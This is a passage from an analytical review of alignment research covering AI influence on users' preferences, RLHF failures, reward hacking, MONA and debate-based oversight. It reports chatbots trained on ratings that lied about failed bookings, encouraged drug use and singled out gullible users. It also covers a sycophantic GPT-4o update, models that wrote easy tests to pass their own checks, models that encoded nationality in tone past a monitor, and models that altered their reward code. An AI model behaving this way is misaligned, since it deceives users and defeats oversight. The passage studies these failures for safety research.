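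One could reply that the model leaves out what distinguishes the cases, such as whether the influence works through false beliefs. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description might separate them, but doubt that anyone could collect all the morally relevant facts for an AI used in every area of life. They also prove that an ordinary problem with one fixed reward function can represent a notion of alignment once someone has chosen it, so the difficulty lies in choosing one.

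The examples are tiny, and the researchers judged which outcomes were undesirable. Finding a fault in each of eight notions does not prove that every possible notion has one. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic because people can help friends whose wishes change without having a theory of how to do it.

### Chatbots trained on users' ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a chatbot learns when it is trained on its users' approval. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Another language model played the users and rated the chatbot with the equivalent of a thumbs up or down. They trained the chatbot on those ratings, had it talk to more simulated users, and repeated this until its ratings stopped rising.

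There were four kinds of conversation:

- **Therapy.** Users want to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and like being encouraged.
- **Booking.** The booking tool fails, but users cannot see this and dislike hearing about errors.
- **Advice.** Users are unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who try it have a good time and rate the rest of the conversation more highly.
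- **Politics.** Users like a chatbot that shares their opinions.

The original model behaved well in nearly all of these conversations, except for some in the advice setting. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging drug use, claiming that failed bookings had gone through, playing down the risks of harmful choices and agreeing with extreme political views. Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest about three times the size of the Llama model, behaved similarly.

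Not every therapy user would reward bad advice, so the researchers repeated that experiment with a mixture of users. Some were dependent on the chatbot and easily led, and the rest were independent. When only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background details and gave it only to them. This still happened when the details did not describe those users as gullible.

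An example shows why so few users are enough. Suppose the 2 per cent of users who are easily led rate encouragement at 1 and sound advice at 0, while everyone else rates encouragement at −1 and sound advice at 1. Giving everyone sound advice earns an average of 0.98, and giving everyone encouragement earns −0.96. Giving encouragement only to the 2 per cent and sound advice to the rest earns 1. The gain over sound advice for everyone is small, but no user's rating falls to offset it, and a check on average behaviour will hardly detect the different treatment of the 2 per cent.

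Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. One was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when the examples made up three quarters of the data. But it improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language, so the model looked safer without being much safer. Those tests were already poor at detecting manipulative models. They often failed to distinguish them from the original model, and they showed no difference when 2 per cent of users were easily led.

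The other safeguard used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to remove harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried versions based on a general instruction, a written set of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and rejected conversations used as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In therapy and politics, the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that passed the filter.

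In the booking task, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of travelling instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Users would have discovered the lie at the airport, but they might never notice that the chatbot had changed what they wanted.

That result and the advice conversations are the closest the study comes to showing a chatbot influencing users' preferences. In the therapy and politics conversations, the chatbot mostly endorsed what users already wanted or believed, and its lies about bookings concerned a plain fact. The researchers call their advice setting unrealistic. The study also had no real users, partly because exposing people to such a chatbot would be hard to justify. It supports the claim that exploitable ratings can teach a model to treat exploitable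 people differently, and that a developer may not find out from standard tests. That claim is narrower than the study's title might suggest.

The study also dates from 2024 and used small models. As the researchers argue, stronger training methods should find such strategies more easily, but a stronger judge might also detect the steering that GPT-4o-mini missed.

### OpenAI's withdrawn update

A related problem appeared in a commercial product six months later. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. In its 2 May account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company wrote that, as well as flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts.

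OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked helpful alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It said that user ratings can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the effect. The model did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in trials with a small share of users. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy, and it went ahead with the release.

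This fits two findings from the simulations, since user ratings pushed a model towards telling people what they wanted to hear and the usual tests missed it. The flattery was widespread enough for users to complain within days, so this was not a case of targeting. A model that flattered only 2 per cent of users would have drawn far fewer complaints. OpenAI changed several things at once, so its account cannot show how much the ratings contributed.

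Neither the simulations nor the withdrawal shows whether flattery changes what real people want. Myra Cheng and colleagues came closer in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), in which people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot was sycophantic became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again, so a developer who trained a chatbot on those ratings would reward it for changing people in this way.

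### Where DeepMind's plan puts influence

Scenario 4 in DeepMind's plan, headed "Paternalism", illustrates this kind of failure. An AI system helping to plan a new city decides that every neighbourhood should have the same layout. It persuades the planners, invents polls that show public support, and hides complaints. It knows that most people would dislike the layout but believes they would agree "if they knew better". One possible cause that Shah and colleagues list is that training occasionally rewarded the system for changing people's minds.

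That is CHAI's diagnosis of the cause, but the scenario also has the city planner distrust human oversight and pursue a long-term goal. The simulated recommender only maximised engagement, and the therapy chatbot was trained on single replies. Even so, when Williams and colleagues had a trained therapy chatbot write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified harmful advice as for the user's own good. That reasoning may not reflect what produced the advice, but it suggests that a paternalistic manner can appear without a long-term plan.

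The plan's account of misalignment cites neither the 2024 paper on changing preferences nor the user-feedback study, though its authors almost certainly knew about both. Dragan co-wrote both, and the 2024 paper's acknowledgements thank Rohin Shah and Tom Everitt, another of the plan's authors, for conversations that helped shape it.

Because the plan defines misalignment by the developer's intent, it covers the video service only if the developer never meant to change anyone's tastes and the change harms users. An overseer with all the service's information could then see what it was doing. Slow changes that nobody intends are among the structural risks that Shah and colleagues leave out of scope. Their examples of these risks include the lock-in of society's values and AI companions that draw people away from real relationships. They also set aside "goal drift", by which they mean changes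 in the AI system's goals during use, not in its users' goals.

Some of the plan's smaller proposals would help. Developers could train AI systems to tell users what they are doing, to check before taking important and irreversible steps, and to act cautiously when a user reacts worse than expected. Bob could then refuse before the AI showed him any conspiracy theories. But once he believed them, he would react well, so the last safeguard would never take effect.

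The plan does treat persuasion as a danger when people misuse it, for example to destabilise a democracy. In September 2025, DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the policy under which it tests models for dangerous capabilities. The addition covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, on a scale that causes severe harm.

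Such a policy addresses what a model can do for someone who wants to manipulate others. In the work by Carroll, Williams and their colleagues, nobody intends to manipulate anyone, and the model influences users because training happened to reward it. Testing how persuasive a model can be on request might not reveal that it treats a few dependent users differently without being asked. The two problems overlap, since a less persuasive model can do less damage in either case.

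By the grades set out earlier, the plan states as fact that rewarding an AI for changing people's minds can cause harm, and it proposes informed oversight as the response. The plan's account of misalignment does not address the 2024 paper's central question of which preferences an AI should serve when a person's preferences change over time.

### Whether reflection can decide

Amplified oversight might still seem to answer that question, because its standard is the judgement people would reach with full understanding and unlimited reflection. In the 2024 paper's terms, that standard is a privileged reward, which gives authority to an idealised judge.

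Philosophers have proposed such judges before. In 1952 Roderick Firth described an ideal observer who knows and perceives everything. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, suggested that AI should serve what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Carroll and colleagues object that nobody can reach such a state, so developers can't collect feedback from anyone in it. This objection is weaker against DeepMind, which needs only a method that comes close enough to the ideal to be useful.

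People would recognize a lot of bad influence if they understood the AI's reasons. Someone who knew that the booking tool had just failed would take the booking chatbot's remark about the weather differently. Flattery and invented polls also depend on people not knowing why the system produced them. When influence works through a false belief, better information is the right remedy.

But the documentary lover and the gossip fan may have no false beliefs. Each can know how the service changed the user and why, and still prefer their own kind of video. Long reflection might bring them to agree, but if it doesn't, the result depends on which of them reflects. Derek can know all the relevant facts and still spend years thinking about whether ambition matters more than happiness.

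In practice, the overseer is usually someone other than the user. This gives some protection, because an AI system that knows nothing about its overseer cannot tailor its influence to that person, as Williams and colleagues point out about paid raters. But it also means that a stranger's considered view can override the user's own. When Diana wants to be left alone on her sofa, it is not obvious that an overseer's view should count for more than hers.

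The judge also needs help from AI systems with this reflection, and their arguments might change what the judge values as well as what the judge knows. If training rewards the system the judge sides with at the end, it uses a form of final reward, the most permissive of the eight notions.

DeepMind could reply that overseers apply the designers' standard of conduct rather than their own tastes. The designers could include a rule that an AI must not try to change what users want unless they ask it to. They would first have to decide what counts as asking, and whether Diana's request on an energetic day still holds when she is tired. Reflection can then help an overseer apply that decision.

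In Scenario 4, Shah and colleagues avoid the difficulty by specifying that people would object to the city plan even if they had all the relevant information, so the AI is wrong by any standard that respects informed judgement. Suppose instead that residents would be fully informed both now and in ten years, and that they would reject the plan today but prefer it to any other after living with it for those ten years. An overseer who knew everything the AI knew would still have to choose between the residents' current preferences and their later ones.

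## When training exploits errors in the reward model

Even when feedback is accurate, a reward model will overrate some answers, and training then pushes the policy towards them. Researchers call this reward hacking or over-optimisation. DeepMind uses a broader term, specification gaming, which also covers problems caused by flawed feedback.

A reward model can be almost perfect on average and still make training go badly wrong. Suppose it scores sensible answers correctly, up to a maximum of 5, but gives a 10 to a type of worthless answer that the original model writes once in 10,000 attempts. The average error is about a thousandth of a point, and a developer who checks 1,000 answers has a 90 per cent chance of never seeing the fault. If the developer generates 10 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, it will be worthless about one time in a thousand, but if they generate 100,000,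 it will be worthless almost every time. Reinforcement learning works like a very large search of this kind, because each high-scoring answer it finds becomes more likely in the next round.

In 2022 Leo Gao and colleagues measured this effect by training against an imperfect reward model and judging quality with a separate gold-standard reward. Quality rose and then fell as training continued, according to Heath's *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026).

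### Goals that leave something out

A reward can also be wrong because it leaves something out. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), both then at CHAI, study a robot whose goal mentions only some of the things a person values. In their model, the person values several attributes of the world and always wants more of each, but resources are limited, so the attributes can't all keep increasing.

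Their example is a recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of the four, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. Well-being and diversity are hard to measure, so the designers tell the recommender to maximise only revenue and engagement. Suppose none of the four can fall below zero, and the recommender starts with plenty of diversity and well-being:

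| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Score on the stated goal | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Early | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimizing the incomplete goal works well at first, so the later damage is easy to miss. Between the last two rows, the score on the stated goal rises by about 0.1 while the true value falls by 1.9. The designers can't tell from the score when to stop, because it rises throughout.

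Theorem 1 generalises the last row. If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum, because otherwise the robot could reduce that attribute a little further and use the freed resources to improve its score.

In the example, the loss is limited because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero. Theorem 2 gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. An omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and pushing the world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or worse for the person than any chosen level. Under these conditions, pursuing any fixed goal that omits something eventually leaves the person worse off than that level, whatever optimisation method the robot uses.

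This can happen when each gain in revenue lowers well-being by more than the last. Suppose the first extra point of revenue lowers well-being by 1 point, the next by 2, the next by 4, and so on. Five points of revenue would lower well-being by 31 points, a net loss of 26, and ten points would lower it by 1,023.

The theorem concerns optimisation that never stops, but real training runs do stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people can avoid the loss by updating the goal. At the start of the example, a small amount of the limited resource adds about seven times as much value when the recommender spends it on revenue or engagement as on diversity or well-being, so the designers were right to choose those two. Once all four attributes reach 5, the advantage is gone and they should stop. More generally, regular updates guarantee improvement for a while if the robot wastes no resources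 and doesn't change the world too quickly between updates.

Another remedy is to forbid the robot from changing anything its goal omits, but someone would first have to identify everything that matters. Combining this restriction with regular updates leads to the best possible state, which in the example has a value of 20.

Developers who use RLHF can update the goal by collecting new comparisons as the policy changes. However, the person in this model sees the whole state of the world before each update. A rater who sees only a log that shows no problems would not know that the goal needed updating.

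A small error in the reward can do as much harm as an omission. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves this for an agent that receives a slight reward for reaching a useful intermediate stage. In a simplified version, an agent needs a key to open a chest worth 100, and a new chest appears only every 100 steps, so opening chests earns about 1 per step. If the designer also rewards the agent with 5 for every step it holds the key, it earns the most by holding the key forever and never opening a chest.

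### Staying close to known behaviour

Developers usually reduce reward hacking by penalising the policy for moving away from the original model. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), all then at Berkeley, work out when this penalty helps.

They define reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as the original chatbot or a typical human driver. A reward counts as a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on that proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did.

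In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars help regulate traffic. The designer wants shorter journeys and uses average speed as the proxy. Among human drivers, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. But the trained cars block the motorway's entry ramps, so traffic on the motorway speeds up while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely. Human drivers almost never block the ramps, so the correlation in their behaviour did not reveal this problem.

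Theorem 5.1 limits how much can go wrong. If r is the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, then:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Both gains are relative to the base policy, each in standard deviations of its own reward. The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the base policy's. Suppose r is 0.8. A policy with a proxy gain of 0.9 and a χ² of 1 must have a true gain of at least 0.375. If more training raises the proxy gain to 1.5 and χ² to 9, the lower limit falls to −0.375, so the policy may now be worse than the base policy.

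The standard penalty in RLHF uses the KL divergence, which penalises very unusual behaviour much less than χ² does. Suppose the trained policy gives a strange type of answer 10 per cent of the time. If that type made up one in 1,000 of the base policy's answers, it adds about 10 to χ² and 0.5 to the KL divergence. If it made up one in a million, it adds about 10,000 to χ² but only 1.2 to the KL divergence.

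Laidlaw and colleagues compare policies by the situations they reach as well as the actions they take. A program that gives a diabetic patient slightly too little insulin each time acts much like a good one, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that writes a single reply, but they differ for agents that take many steps.

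The researchers tested these penalties on five tasks. The table shows the true reward, where higher is better, with traffic and insulin in thousands.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | Standard KL penalty | χ² penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
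| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Training without a penalty made every policy worse than its base policy, so some penalty is clearly worth having. The case for replacing the standard penalty is strong for insulin but weak for chatbots, where the difference is smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The chatbot's "true" reward was also a larger reward model, which the researchers found training could exploit too.

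The figures overstate how well all the penalties would work in practice, because the researchers reported results for the strength of each penalty that did best on the true reward. A developer who needs a proxy can't measure the true reward, so couldn't choose the strength this way. Staying close to the base policy also rules out good behaviour that is very different from it. In the pandemic task, training with the χ² penalty achieved only about a ninth of the improvement that training on the true reward did.

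### Which problems need more than RLHF

Reward hacking is one of 23 problems listed in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023). The 32 authors include Rachel Freedman, Micah Carroll, Anand Siththaranjan and Dragan from Berkeley, and Hadfield-Menell, who had moved to MIT. Two others, Lauro Langosco and David Lindner, are former CHAI interns. Dragan and Lindner later co-wrote DeepMind's plan.

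The survey lists ten problems with human feedback, five with reward models, six with policies, and two with training a reward model and a policy together. It calls 13 of them tractable, meaning better versions of RLHF could reasonably deal with them. It calls the other ten fundamental, meaning overcoming them would take a method other than RLHF. Casper and colleagues admit the boundary is not sharp. For example, careless mistakes by raters count as tractable, although no developer will eliminate them entirely.

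Four of the five reward-model problems, including reward hacking, are fundamental. People's inability to judge difficult work is also fundamental. In one experiment the survey cites, people with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries.

Later work has mostly confirmed the fundamental problems. Casper and colleagues warned that a single reward function can't represent a diverse society, and Gölz and colleagues' 2025 result on lost average value supports this. Casper and colleagues also warned that reward models learn the wrong lessons from correct data. In the 2026 tests, some reward models overcorrected for length, which suggests that developers can reduce a particular error without making the reward model reliable.

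The survey calls both raters' biases and their limited view of what the AI did tractable. Research has made some progress on bias. For example, Horter and colleagues' 2026 method gives less weight to suspect choices. But calling the limited view tractable now looks too optimistic, because Lang and colleagues later showed that more comparisons can't always make up for what raters don't see. Lang and Forré's 2025 proposal might ease this problem.

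### How DeepMind's list compares

Shah and colleagues call specification gaming "very common and hard to avoid", so they expect training to reward some kind of misaligned goal. They also worry about where it could lead, citing an experiment in which language models that had learned minor forms of gaming, such as flattery, occasionally went on to alter the code that calculated their own reward.

The plan does not cite the survey, but it covers much of the same ground:

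| Problem in the survey | The survey's label | Response in DeepMind's plan |
|---|---|---|
| People can't judge difficult work | Fundamental | Use AI systems to help them |
| Models can mislead people | Fundamental | Have another AI system point out flaws |
| A single reward can't represent a diverse society | Fundamental | Let designers choose the standard |
| Reward models fail on unfamiliar inputs | Fundamental | Train on a wider range of inputs, especially ones that cause failures |
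| Training exploits an imperfect reward | Fundamental | Improve oversight and limit how much the policy explores |
| Policies tend to seek power | Fundamental | Restrict what the AI system can access, and monitor it |
| Users can trick models into misbehaving | Tractable | Train models to resist, and monitor their use |

Better oversight is only part of the solution to reward hacking. Any rater would have rejected the worthless answer that scores 10 in the example, but the developer never showed it to one. Shah and colleagues therefore also want developers to look for inputs on which a reward model fails and to collect judgements on them. Limiting exploration makes a policy less likely to find such an answer, but they acknowledge that it also makes creative solutions less likely.

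They warn that a possible fix, training the policy against a monitor that detects bad behaviour, may teach the policy to hide the behaviour rather than abandon it.

The plan's optimistic case, in which methods like RLHF are "largely sufficient", is compatible with the survey, because a problem that RLHF can't eliminate may still be small enough to tolerate. Both groups recommend several layers of protection. Casper and colleagues add that the layers may fail together, since many of RLHF's problems also affect other methods.

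### Training on approval instead of outcomes

DeepMind had proposed a more specific remedy in January 2025, called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). Four of the paper's seven authors, including Lindner and Shah, also worked on the plan.

MONA targets reward hacks that take several steps, where an early action pays off only because of a later one. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such hacks because it rewards an action for everything that follows. MONA rewards each action only for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer expects it to be later:

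reward for an action = immediate reward + overseer's approval

The overseer must give this approval without seeing what the action led to. An agent can then learn long-term plans that look sensible to the overseer in advance. But it gains nothing from a plan whose benefits only the agent can foresee, so the overseer can prevent a hack without recognising it.

The main experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, with 649 short programming problems for training and 500 for evaluation. The model wrote ten tests for each problem, then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of Gemini scored the tests from 0 to 1 for being valid and correct, but ignored whether they covered the problem well. The code's score was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, and this counted ten times as much as the score for the tests.

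The model could therefore cheat by writing tests that were correct but too easy. One of the problems asks whether a triangle has at least two equal sides. If all ten tests use triangles that do, a program that always answers "true" passes every one. Suppose honest code would pass six of ten varied tests:

| Tests | Score for tests | Score for code | Reward for writing the tests, ordinary training | Reward for writing the tests, MONA |
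|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Too easy | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training favours the easy tests because they make the next step easier. Under MONA, both sets of tests earn the same reward, so training does not favour the easy ones.

Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times. With ordinary training, the model learned to write easy tests and scored highly on them, but its code did badly on good tests the researchers had kept back. With MONA, the model scored lower on its own tests and higher on the researchers' tests, although both methods used the same scores for each step.

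The setting was somewhat artificial. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers made room for improvement by telling it that it was a bad programmer and should write incorrect code. Without that instruction, the model still learned to cheat under ordinary training but learned nothing new under MONA.

In another experiment, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used only the summary to decide whether to accept the applicant. The researchers had arranged the data so that the right answer was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an identical English applicant's with concern. A monitor looking for references to nationality missed this almost completely.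 With MONA, nationality made no difference to the decisions.

The hidden signals returned when the researchers based approval on outcomes, specifically on what a fixed copy of the model decided after reading each summary. An overseer who wants to prevent these hacks must therefore judge whether a plan looks good before seeing its result, even when waiting would give a more accurate verdict.

Under this restriction, an agent trained with MONA won't learn brilliant strategies that no overseer could have foreseen, such as move 37, which helped DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It can still improve on its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do from each point onwards, the agent will score at least as well as that expert. But because of the limitation on what agents can learn, they advised against using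 MONA on the systems of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring for the time being. AI agents now take on much longer tasks, so that advice may no longer hold.

MONA also doesn't prevent single-step hacks. In the programming experiment, the model could still have written code that simply listed the expected answer to each test. A chatbot can still flatter a user in a single reply, and an agent still benefits from misleading the overseer about its current action. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend combining MONA with better oversight.

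Heath, an independent researcher, re-examined the simplest of DeepMind's experiments, in which an agent on a small grid is meant to push one box into a hole. It can cheat by blocking a camera and pushing in two boxes. In DeepMind's published data, the agent cheated 91.5 per cent of the time after ordinary training and never with MONA, which produced the intended behaviour 99.9 per cent of the time. These figures confirm what DeepMind reported, but they aren't a new test.

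Heath's new experiments replaced the ideal overseer with one that had learned from examples, as a real one would have to. The agent in the best run never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9 per cent of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in DeepMind's version, and Heath attributes the low success rate to too little training. An agent that seldom manages to push one box into the hole has little chance to cheat with two, so the run is weak evidence that a learned overseer would keep MONA safe.

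## How amplified oversight is meant to repair human feedback

MONA and most other remedies for the failures of human feedback depend on an overseer who can tell a good plan from a bad one. DeepMind expects people to find this harder as AI systems improve. To keep human judgement useful, it proposes amplified oversight, in which AI systems help the people who judge them.

### Why human overseers need help

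The case for amplified oversight starts from the assumption that AI ability is not limited to the human level. Shah and colleagues point to tasks on which machines already outperform people. In 2024 the best chess program had a rating of 3643 on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength, while the highest rating a person had reached was Magnus Carlsen's 2882. At those ratings, the program would be expected to beat Carlsen 98.8 per cent of the time. AI systems are also becoming more general, and Shah and colleagues know of no principled reason why progress should stop at the level of the best people.

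A wider gap makes supervision harder. Dragan and colleagues use the example of AlphaGo's move 37, because even Go experts did not see how good it was at the time. Raters scoring it on the spot might well have marked it down, and a system trained on their scores would have learned not to play it. Supervision is also harder because AI systems can produce far more work than people can read.

Shah and colleagues conclude that people alone cannot oversee sufficiently powerful AI systems. People can still be useful judges, because judging can be much easier than doing. A chess beginner who could never beat Magnus Carlsen can still see who won the game. Amplified oversight is meant to turn questions that people can't judge into ones they can.

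### The two parts of the target

Informed oversight would require overseers to know everything an AI system knew and to judge all its outputs correctly. Amplified oversight aims for this on one output at a time. Feedback on each output should be as good as if the overseer understood all the reasons the system produced it and could reflect without limit on the right decision.

Understanding the system's reasons would deal with cases where the rater lacks information or misreads it. If an agent discards an error message because clean logs score better, an overseer who knows this won't reward the clean log. The same applies to a security hole that the system has detected but the rater overlooks.

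Unlimited reflection would correct carelessness and systematic errors. Shah and colleagues say biases lead people to decisions they would not endorse on deeper reflection, so an overseer who had finished reflecting would not make those decisions.

Even if amplified oversight met both parts of the target, it would not settle disagreements between raters who want different things or correct a reward model's errors on answers that no overseer sees.

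### From checkable answers to debate

DeepMind's plan sets out several methods, starting with those that need the least oversight. If a program can check the answer, as with many mathematical problems, the developer can reward answers that pass. If no program can check the answer but people can do the task, they can write examples for the AI system to imitate. If writing examples is too slow or difficult, people can compare the system's outputs instead, which is RLHF.

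RLHF breaks down once people can't judge the outputs. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI system that writes legal contracts of several thousand pages. If a contract has 4,000 pages and a lawyer can check 20 pages an hour, a single rating takes 200 hours, or about five working weeks, and training needs thousands of ratings.

A second AI system, trained to find flaws, makes the lawyer's task much smaller. It might point to three lines on page 2,140 that let the supplier cancel with 30 days' notice, though the client asked for 90. The lawyer can check those lines in a few minutes.

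But the critic may be wrong or may mislead the lawyer. For example, a clause elsewhere in the contract might override those three lines. If training rewards the critic whenever the lawyer accepts a criticism, the critic will learn to make criticisms that look right, which is the original problem with human feedback.

Debate deals with this by having another AI system criticise the criticism. Two copies of a system argue in front of a judge, and training rewards the one the judge sides with. The copy defending the contract might reply that page 3,302 extends the notice period to 90 days. The critic answers that page 3,302 covers only renewals, and the lawyer reads one more line to see which is right.

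*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from programming. An AI reviewer flags one function in a large code change as returning the wrong value. The debate narrows to how a particular library behaves, and then to which version the company runs. The judge can settle it by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the code.

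Debate is meant to make honesty the best way to win, even if neither debater is otherwise inclined to tell the truth. A single AI system explaining its own work to the judge would have no opponent to expose a convincing but false explanation. Debate still can't reveal a flaw that neither copy of the system detects.

### Why a debate can settle what nobody can check

Shah and colleagues compare these methods to classes of problems in complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size:

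- **P** contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Finding the shortest route between two towns is in P.
- **NP** contains the yes-or-no problems where every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check quickly. It may be hard to work out whether a van can visit 50 towns within 1,000 miles, but anyone can check a proposed route by adding up the distances.
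- **PSPACE** contains the problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves.

Writing an example for an AI system to imitate is like solving a problem in P, and rating an output is like checking a proof for a problem in NP. Most researchers believe that NP is larger than P, though nobody has proved this.

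The board game shows how debate could go further, by letting a judge settle a question that has no obvious short proof. To show that the first player can force a win, you need a strategy with a reply to everything the opponent might do, and with 10 options per turn and 20 turns, there are 100 billion billion possible games. But two perfect players can answer the question by playing once. If the first player can force a win, they will, and a judge who knows the rules only has to look at the final position.

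In a debate, each argument is a move, and the judge follows one path through a huge tree of possible arguments. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. They proved that, if the debaters play perfectly, a judge who can only make quick checks can use debate to decide any problem in PSPACE.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) show in *Debate is efficient with your time* that the judge doesn't have to read the whole debate. One debater writes out every step of a calculation, the other points to a step that is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a calculation of s elementary steps, the judge needs to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, where a bit is a single 0 or 1. For about a million steps, that is 23 bits: 20 to identify the step the opponent picked and three to check it.

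It is less clear what these results imply for real AI systems. Unlike a board game, an argument about a contract often has no rules that determine who has won. The theorems also show only that the honest side has a winning strategy, and a real system would have to learn it in training. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) questions whether the results imply that people could supervise AI systems that solve PSPACE problems, and argues that learning should be central to the theory of oversight.

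### How a dishonest debater can win

Debate works only if lying without getting caught is harder than refuting a lie. A dishonest debater has an advantage because it can change its story to suit the argument. If the critic attacks one part of the contract, the defender can say that Schedule B overrides clause 12. If the critic attacks another part, the defender can say the opposite. The judge follows only one path through the tree of arguments, so never sees the contradiction.

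Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano proposed cross-examination to prevent this. At any point, a debater can erase its opponent's memory of the current debate and ask it whether a statement is true. The opponent then can't tailor its answer to help its case, and it loses if the answer contradicts what it said before. In theory, this extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose proofs are far too long for any judge to read.

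Another weakness is that the 2018 theorem gives the debaters unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, limit the debaters to a realistic amount of computation. They prove that if people could verify an answer by reflecting on it at enormous length, a debate can verify it with a small, fixed number of human judgements. This is close to the "unlimited reflection" part of DeepMind's target. However, a debater must be able to write out its full reasoning in a form that people could check. A coding system would have to explain why every part of its program works, even though the judge would read almost none of the explanation.

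Letting debaters break a claim into parts only when challenged would avoid that work, but it allows obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can split a false claim into parts so that both debaters know there is an error but neither can find it.

Barnes gave an example with prime numbers in 2020. If a number is the product of two huge primes, a computer can quickly tell that it is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides all the possible factors into ten ranges, and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. The honest debater knows that this is false for at least one range but has to guess which. If it guesses correctly, its opponent splits that range into ten more. If only one range in each round contains a factor, the honest debater has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing correctly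 six times in a row.

Obfuscation also occurred in earlier experiments with debate. Shah and colleagues listed obfuscated arguments as an unsolved problem in the plan DeepMind published in April 2025.

### Arguments that survive small doubts

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced two months later, no longer requires the honest side to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim, and a person judges the last one. The prover gains if the estimator was wrong in the direction the prover said.

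This makes obfuscation much less rewarding. Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, and neither debater knows which one is false. The estimator can give each subclaim a 90 per cent probability of being true, while saying that exactly one is false and so the whole claim fails. The prover will probably pick a true subclaim, for which 90 per cent is only 10 points too low, so it gains very little.

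An honest prover can win because a dishonest estimator has trouble staying consistent. For example, the estimator might give a true claim a probability of 20 per cent, while its probabilities for the subclaims imply 80 per cent. If the prover said that 20 per cent was too low, it receives a reward for the 60-point difference. Later rounds carry larger rewards, so catching an inconsistency late makes up for earlier losses.

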